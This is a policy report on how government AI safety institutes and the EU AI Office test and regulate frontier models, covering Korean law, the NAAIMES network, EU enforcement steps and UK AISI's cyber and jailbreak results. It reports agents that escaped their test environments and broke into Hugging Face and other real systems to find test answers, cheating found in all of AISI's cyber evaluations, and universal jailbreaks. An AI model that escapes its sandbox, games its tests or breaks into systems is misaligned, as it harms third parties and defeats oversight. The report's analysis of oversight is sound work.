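According to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the act does impose duties on developers of the largest models. Article 32 covers an AI system if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister.

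The reports go to the minister, and Article 32 does not mention the institute. The institute contributes earlier by drafting the safety guideline, which the ministry assigned to it when dividing the guidelines under the act among its agencies. This fits Araujo and colleagues' distinction between developing a standard and setting one, because the institute works out good practice and the minister decides what the law requires. The institute still has a stronger position than the British one, because a Korean developer that ignored the safety guideline might struggle to convince the minister that it had met Article 32.

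The minister is clearly a regulator, with the power to specify how companies must carry out their duties, investigate them, order them to correct or suspend a service, and fine them. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has held back investigations and fines for a year, until January 2027, except in grave cases such as loss of life. Park also notes that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold when he wrote, and that only a few American ones probably had. The research group Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on foreign companies, for which a $20,000 fine is negligible. A suspension order would matter more to them, if a Korean minister were willing to issue one against an American company.

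*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends that the Assembly give the institute powers that Article 12 leaves out: to test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish what it finds. ITIF would also drop the computing threshold because it considers the amount of computing a poor predictor of risk. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* said the institute will "oversee" safety assessments, which overstates its authority under Article 32. The institute may be able to take on a larger role without new legislation. The list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes one on delegating authority and entrusting tasks, which the minister could perhaps use to have the institute check companies' reports on his behalf.

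For now, the institute works with developers much as its British counterpart does. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on sharing evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). Two days after that announcement, the ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on safety and cybersecurity, as OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026) reports. The act had been in force for five months by then, but the government still relied on voluntary technical cooperation.

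The institute has also found partners abroad. In January 2026 the US State Department ran a four-day exchange at Pangyo on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 30 of the institute's researchers met 11 Americans from the department, two national laboratories and the American centre, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The meeting would probably have taken place without Article 12.

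### Bodies made out of other bodies

Japan, France and China have built institutes that depend heavily on other organisations. Japan's has a small staff under a council of ministries and mainly produces methods for others to use. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, it extended its evaluation guide to models that handle more than text. It also added detailed steps to its guide on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, after trying the steps on a prototype. It released its evaluation software and data sets for anyone to use, according to Japan AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. Companies can use these guides and tools without showing the institute a model, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties.

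France's INESIA brings together four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state unit that analyses digital platforms for the authorities that regulate them. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps steer it. PEReN gives INESIA a working link to regulators that several better-funded institutes lack. INESIA's capacity depends on how many people its four members can spare.

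In China, binding rules came before the safety body, which is an association of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Park lists Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, all in force by September 2025. Under the generative AI rules of 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The cyberspace regulator runs that system, and the safety body has no published role in it. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) count China's body, along with those of India, France and Chile, among the institutes that appeared around the Paris summit of February 2025. Its main value to foreign governments is probably as a point of contact for their own institutes.

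### The network and its new name

The governments that had agreed in Seoul to link their institutes launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having announced an institute. India and China have safety bodies but are not members.

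In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. This dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American governments had done with their institutes earlier that year. Britain took on the new role of coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is a fair description, since the network works on how to measure AI models. It has no authority over its members, and each government decides what to do about the models.

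The network's two leading members explain its purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of building public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the network. It lists the centre's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and says the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Scientists can work together under these conditions, but a regulator that had to defend a decision based on an American test would have more reason to worry.

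The San Diego talks produced eight points of agreement, published in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and test in more than one language. They should also check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. Few researchers would object to these points, but the members left five harder questions open, including how much to publish when a detailed method might help someone misuse a model, and how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

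The network finished its first guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software, often another language model, to grade the answers. It is practical and clear about the technique's limits. Evaluators who automate grading may end up testing whatever is easy to grade, so the guide recommends comparing a sample of the automatic scores with human judgement. It also warns that the questions may have been in a model's training data.

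Subjects outside the guide's scope include attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps its user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it could still have no agreed way to judge whether a score is alarming.

### Three joint tests

The network has run three joint exercises, and in each the members were mostly testing their own methods.

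American, British and Singaporean specialists led the first joint test, which the network presented at its launch in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published, for its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that are not in a text it has just read. The teams chose these ordinary subjects, rather than weapons or hacking, to learn whether separate laboratories would get the same scores. The scores often differed. Small differences in method changed them, as did techniques that make a model cheaper to run, so two institutes could report different results for what they both called the same model.

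In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two models with published weights in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model past its safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The safeguards varied in strength between languages and between kinds of harm, and the automatic judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. The second finding matters more for this kind of cooperation, because if the judge makes more mistakes in Telugu than in English, a difference between two countries' scores may come from the judge rather than the model.

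The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of models with open and closed weights. They said they were studying how to run such tests and that the scores were secondary. Evaluators need a record of what an agent did to tell whether it failed because it lacked the skill, because a tool broke, or because they allowed it too few steps.

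The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine members as participants. The only member missing is the American centre, whose country is home to most of the leading developers. None of the three exercises used an unreleased model, so the members have not practised together the pre-release testing that most governments say they want an institute to do.

### The Oxford proposal for Brussels and London

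Two institutions might manage more than ten can. In March 2025 Thurnherr and colleagues published a brief, through Oxford's AI governance programme, on how the EU AI Office and the British institute could divide their work. The two bodies overlap in evaluating general-purpose models and watching for new risks. The brief sorts their common tasks into four levels of engagement:

- *collaboration*, where both teams work on one problem together;
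- *coordination*, where each adjusts its own work to avoid duplication and keep the results compatible;
- *communication*, where they share information without expecting the other side to change anything;
- *separation*, where each works alone.

How closely two bodies should work together depends mostly on how sensitive the information is and whether one could do the job without the other. Joint tests of models already on the market belong under collaboration. A policy on who evaluates which systems belongs under coordination, and sharing incident reports belongs under communication. Tests that need secret information or unusually deep access to a model belong under separation.

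On coordination, the brief proposes that each body do what it is best at. The British institute would develop new methods and study the most advanced capabilities. The AI Office would standardise evaluations, fit them into the regulatory process and support outside evaluators. This made good sense in March 2025, when the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the Office had not run a technical evaluation or appointed a lead scientific adviser. The brief singles out the institute's tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as useful to the Office and to companies that must show they comply with EU law. It suggests a memorandum of understanding as a starting point, and rotating researchers between the two bodies.

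The brief also lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as a form of collaboration, but gives no procedure for it. This would be difficult under the brief's own scheme, because the tests that the AI Office would most want from the British institute are those on national security risks before a model's release, and these are the brief's leading example of work that the two bodies should keep separate. Some companies might also stop giving the British institute access if the results went straight to an office that can fine them. A memorandum could set confidentiality rules, but companies would still have to trust both bodies to follow them.

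### Relying on another country's test

Suppose the British institute finds that a new American model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and South Korea's minister then has to decide whether the developer has met its duties under Article 32. The minister has a small institute and no copy of the model, so the British result is the best evidence available, but he would need to know more about it before using it.

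He would first have to confirm that the British institute tested the model Koreans are using. Developers change their models and safeguards often, and a test with the safeguards switched off measures something different from a test with them on. He would also need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. As the NAAIMES guide explains, weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. The guide therefore says evaluators should score answers the same way for every model, but may need different prompts to get the best out of each. Two sound tests of the same model can produce different results because of differences in elicitation alone.

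The minister would then want the records behind the headline result, but the network's members disagree about disclosure. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous details such as data on weapons. The Korean institute's director said the institute would not disclose the results of its planned evaluations externally, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. If Korea kept to that policy, it would have little basis for objecting when another institute withheld its own results. The British institute would probably also need the developer's permission to share anything about a model still under test.

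Even when the full records are available, a foreign result has to withstand a legal challenge. A developer facing a suspension order would ask why the minister trusted a laboratory that no Korean authority had inspected, and whether the developer could see and contest the evidence.

Governments have solved a version of this problem for chemicals. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have had to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and rules of good practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories. The system spares companies and regulators repeated tests, but each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. The next table compares this system with the AI network.

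| What reliance requires | OECD system for chemicals | AI network, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | Detailed guidelines for each kind of test | One guide, on automated evaluations only |
| Quality rules for the tester | Principles of good laboratory practice | General points of consensus |
| Checks on the tester | Inspection by national authorities | None |
| Duty to accept the results | Binding on member countries | None |
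| Decision on the product | Stays with each country | Stays with each country |

The network has started on the first two rows but not the next two. Some of the groundwork is under way elsewhere. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) reports work on conformity assessment, the formal checking of products against a standard. The Oxford brief proposes consistent ways to accredit the people who develop evaluations. Institutes would also need secure infrastructure for evaluations to share sensitive models and results, but Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists this as a research topic.

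Recognising test results is also harder for AI than for chemicals, because a compound stays the same after the test. A developer may update a model within weeks, and testers keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do. Any agreement to recognise results would need an expiry date, or a rule on which changes to a model require a new test. The members would also need to agree on methods for testing agents and safeguards, the two areas where a regulator is most likely to want help. The network plans to address agents next.

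A regulator could make limited use of foreign tests much sooner, without any agreement between governments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up outside the test conditions. A developer could try to meet that standard with the results of a British test, or attach them to the report it owes the Korean minister. The regulator would weigh them as part of the developer's evidence. But the developer chooses which results to submit, and has little reason to volunteer any that count against it.

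## The EU AI Office, a regulator that also evaluates

The EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test a model with access that the developer may not refuse, and use the findings in a case that can end with a fine or the model's removal from the European market. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Office runs evaluations, while the Commission as a whole requests access, requires changes and imposes fines.

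The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of requests for information but had not announced any compelled evaluations, corrective orders or fines.

### Which companies have duties

The Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

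Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which are capable enough to cause harm on a scale that affects the whole Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. The provider must evaluate the model (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Providers that release a model under an open licence still have these duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

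Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, it received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discussed how to improve the companies' practices. The Commission says it still prefers dialogue but may use its new enforcement powers where dialogue falls short. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

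### The steps from an alert to a fine

The steps form a rough order, though the Commission can skip some of them.

| Step | Article | Trigger | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or believes that a model meets the test for systemic risk | None |
| Request for information | 91 | The Commission needs information to check compliance | Yes, from August |
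| Evaluation | 92 | The provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Corrective measure | 93 | The provider has to be brought into line with Article 53 or 54, or an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | None |
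| Fine | 101 | The provider broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a required measure, on purpose or through negligence | None |

The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission to advise it, can send the Commission a qualified alert. This requires a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 must agree. They must give the facts and their reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it may use its other powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

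The Commission can also act without an alert. A company that has built a product on someone else's model can file a complaint against the model's provider, and employees or contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Under Article 91, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible for the answer even if a lawyer responds on its behalf.

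The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model for compliance only after it has requested information and found it insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without that step. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

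*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedural rules. Access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not hamper the test with technical limits. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn the test and prepare for the next one. The main restraint is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify in its decision what it wants and by when.

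Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" corrective measures, but a provider that fails to carry one out risks a fine. The Commission can require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission therefore needs an evaluation that gave rise to serious and substantiated concern. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the harshest measures available, on no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate". A provider that challenged a recall in court would surely argue that the Commission should have tested the model first.

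A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by changing its conduct, without a formal finding against it. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

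The Act does not require approval before release, but the July procedural rules come close to letting the Commission block one. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act do not contain this power. If the Commission used it to stop a launch, the provider would have an obvious argument that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature did not grant.

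**Fine.** The ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion:

- 3% of €10 billion is €300 million;
- €300 million is more than €15 million, so the ceiling is €300 million.

The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up that took in €100 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

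*Article 101* sets the same ceiling for all four grounds, so a provider can be fined as much for denying evaluators access to a model as for breaking the safety rules. The article has no lower tier for refusing information or access, although Lawfare gives a ceiling of 1% for this. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years after the conduct ends to act. Any formal step, even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

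### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right for all of them, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

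The Commission sent two sets. In one, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients.

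The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but they were binding under the text of the Act. Mondaq explains that when the Office supervises AI systems (the finished products) rather than models, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for model providers. In practice, though, a company could apparently ignore the first letter without immediately risking a fine. According to Euractiv, the Office would first send a second request.

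Most of the later activity concerns two sets of incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for the test answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had left those tests connected to the internet.

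Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation consisted of asking the companies for information, because the Commission considered what they had volunteered insufficient. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent further questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

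On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the formal process that can lead to a fine, but would not establish that either company had broken the law.

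Two other events are easy to confuse with this record but do not belong in it. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, but it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but this was only an answer at a press briefing. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

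### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The planned cases may depend on an exemption in the AI Act. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, legal specialists therefore doubt that it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

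The official's argument makes practical sense, since a break-in at a real company happens outside the laboratory. It is less convincing as a reading of the text, because the exception for real-world testing was written for planned trials and neither company planned to attack anyone.

Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use, and it would be odd to impose that duty and then exempt all development from it. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar case, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could argue that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market. That argument would not cover any test that used a released model, so the Commission's question about which models were involved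 is important.

If the courts side with the companies, the Office will keep its powers over released models but lose much of its authority over them before release, when developers run their riskiest tests.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code can cite this as evidence of compliance, but others must show compliance another way. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

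OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A signatory to that chapter has to report three kinds of thing to the Office. It sends in its safety framework, the document in which it explains which risks it tests for and what level of risk it will accept. For each new model it submits a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It also reports serious incidents, with a first deadline that depends on the harm:

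- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would most likely fall under the five-day rule. But the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, which is a weakness because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

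The Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them but does not require outside evaluators, although Virkkunen told the journalists that these providers have a legal obligation to let outside experts test their models. Under the Code, signatories are expected to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator can be found. A provider that has not signed could try to satisfy Article 55 with internal tests alone.

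In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) criticises the whole arrangement for leaving too much to the companies. Providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism fits the Code's safety frameworks well, since two companies can set different levels of acceptable risk and both follow the Code. It applies less to an evaluation under Article 92, in which the Office can choose its own tests and decide when it has seen enough. The Office has yet to run one publicly, so for now safety testing relies mostly on the companies' definitions.

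### Staff, laboratories and speed

In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125. The British institute's count is similar but covers only technical staff, while the Office's includes lawyers, economists and administrators. Several of the Office's units promote AI research and the use of AI in industry, and one deals with the safety of the most advanced models.

The Office contracts out much of the specialised work. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for help with evaluations. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider social harms, as well as software for testing agents. The tender's total value is roughly an eighth of what the British institute spends in one year. The Commission can also use its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and members of the scientific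 panel, whom it may appoint as evaluators without another selection procedure.

This is a sensible way to start, but it makes independence harder to ensure. Few firms can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those already work for the developers. Irregular, the company involved in the misconfigured tests, was Anthropic's testing partner. Under the July rules, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify the expert. The provider under evaluation can also object to the choice. Applying the rules strictly could leave the Office with very few candidates, but applying them leniently would give a developer's lawyers grounds for a challenge.

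Members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act have worried about the Office's recruitment since it opened in 2024. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office got its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only around the time enforcement began. The Commission replies that it has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers, but does not say how many evaluators, how much money or how much computing capacity that involves. Figures or a finished evaluation would make its answer more convincing.

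The Commission has a better defense against the charge of slowness. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations can follow. In September, Regnier said more bluntly that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore." The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect in August, which was quick by Brussels standards. Under the Digital Services Act, it took two years from opening proceedings against X in December 2023 to issue its first fine.

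Two years would be far too long for a frontier model, because its developer may have replaced it twice by then, so orders and binding commitments are likely to matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single payment. The Commission also has a political reason to prefer a settlement, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

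According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed the more direct remedy of placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. These teams could watch tests as they happen, including those that go wrong, so the Commission would no longer learn of incidents from the newspapers. The teams would need the same scarce specialists whom the Office now hires by contract.

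## What institutes test and what the results can show

The EU AI Office can test a model against its developer's wishes but has not publicly done so. The best evidence on what government testing can establish therefore comes from Britain's institute, AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. In 2026 it published several results in enough detail for outsiders to follow its reasoning. Those results show fairly well what a model did under particular conditions. Whether a product is safe enough to release also depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept, which no test can measure.

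### From a risk to a report

An evaluation begins with a harm that a government wants to understand. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Each is too broad to test, so evaluators narrow it to a task that a model can attempt and they can score. To study AI-assisted attacks on companies, for example, they might test whether a model can take over one simulated company network.

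The evaluators then choose the version of the model, its tools, whether its safeguards stay on, and how much computing it may use. They measure computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and this limit can decide the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) capped its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expected models to do even better with more.

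A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. They then read the transcripts, usually with the help of software. This can change the score, because a model that reached the answer by a shortcut in a cyber test would otherwise count as a skilled attacker. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The final report should give the success rate and the conditions under which it was measured.

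### Questions, novices and safeguards

The cheapest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. By December 2025 the leading systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A high score is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could use the answers, since much laboratory work depends on practical skill.

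Evaluators compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet, and call the difference the model's uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. A regulator would need the two rates behind that ratio, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would be far more alarming. Writing a protocol is only one stage of the work, although the department said that models were also helping non-experts with practical laboratory tasks.

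To test safeguards, AISI's specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method that gets past a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is real progress, but several hours is still a short time for a determined specialist, and AISI bypassed every system it tested. The figure also depends on the attackers' methods, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for finding such jailbreaks.

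Models with published weights need other protection, because anyone who downloads one can remove any filter around it. In October 2026 the institute tested whether developers of biological models could protect them by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The method worked and did little damage to other abilities, but a user might be able to undo it with further training.

### An attack in 32 steps

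Short cyber tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

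In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at this range. The model finished three, and no model had finished the range before. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten.

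A regulator could conclude from the April test that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, once someone has given it access. One success would have been enough to show this. The test does not show that the model would defeat a well-defended company, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute made both points itself.

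### What ten runs can establish

Claims about *how often* a model succeeds need more than a single success. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, and a Wilson interval expresses how rough. It is the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For *n* runs with an observed success rate *p*, and with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

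(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10 runs, *p* is 0.3 and the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The table shows intervals for the other relevant results, or a one-sided 95% bound where a model always failed or always succeeded.

| Result | Observed rate | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | About 11% to 60% |
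| 6 of 10 | 60% | About 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | Up to about 26% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | About 78% or more |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%. Overlap does not prove that the versions are equally good, so a direct comparison is better. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). These 20 runs therefore cannot establish that the newer version was the better attacker.

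Other evidence makes an improvement likely. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. April's version had never finished it.

A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability, as GPT-5.5's scores show. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises the institute's first report on the model, gives 2 of 10 for the same range, while the institute's May post gives 3 of 10. The confidence interval for 2 of 10 runs from about 6% to 51%, so the two scores are hardly different and neither is a sound basis for a newspaper ranking.

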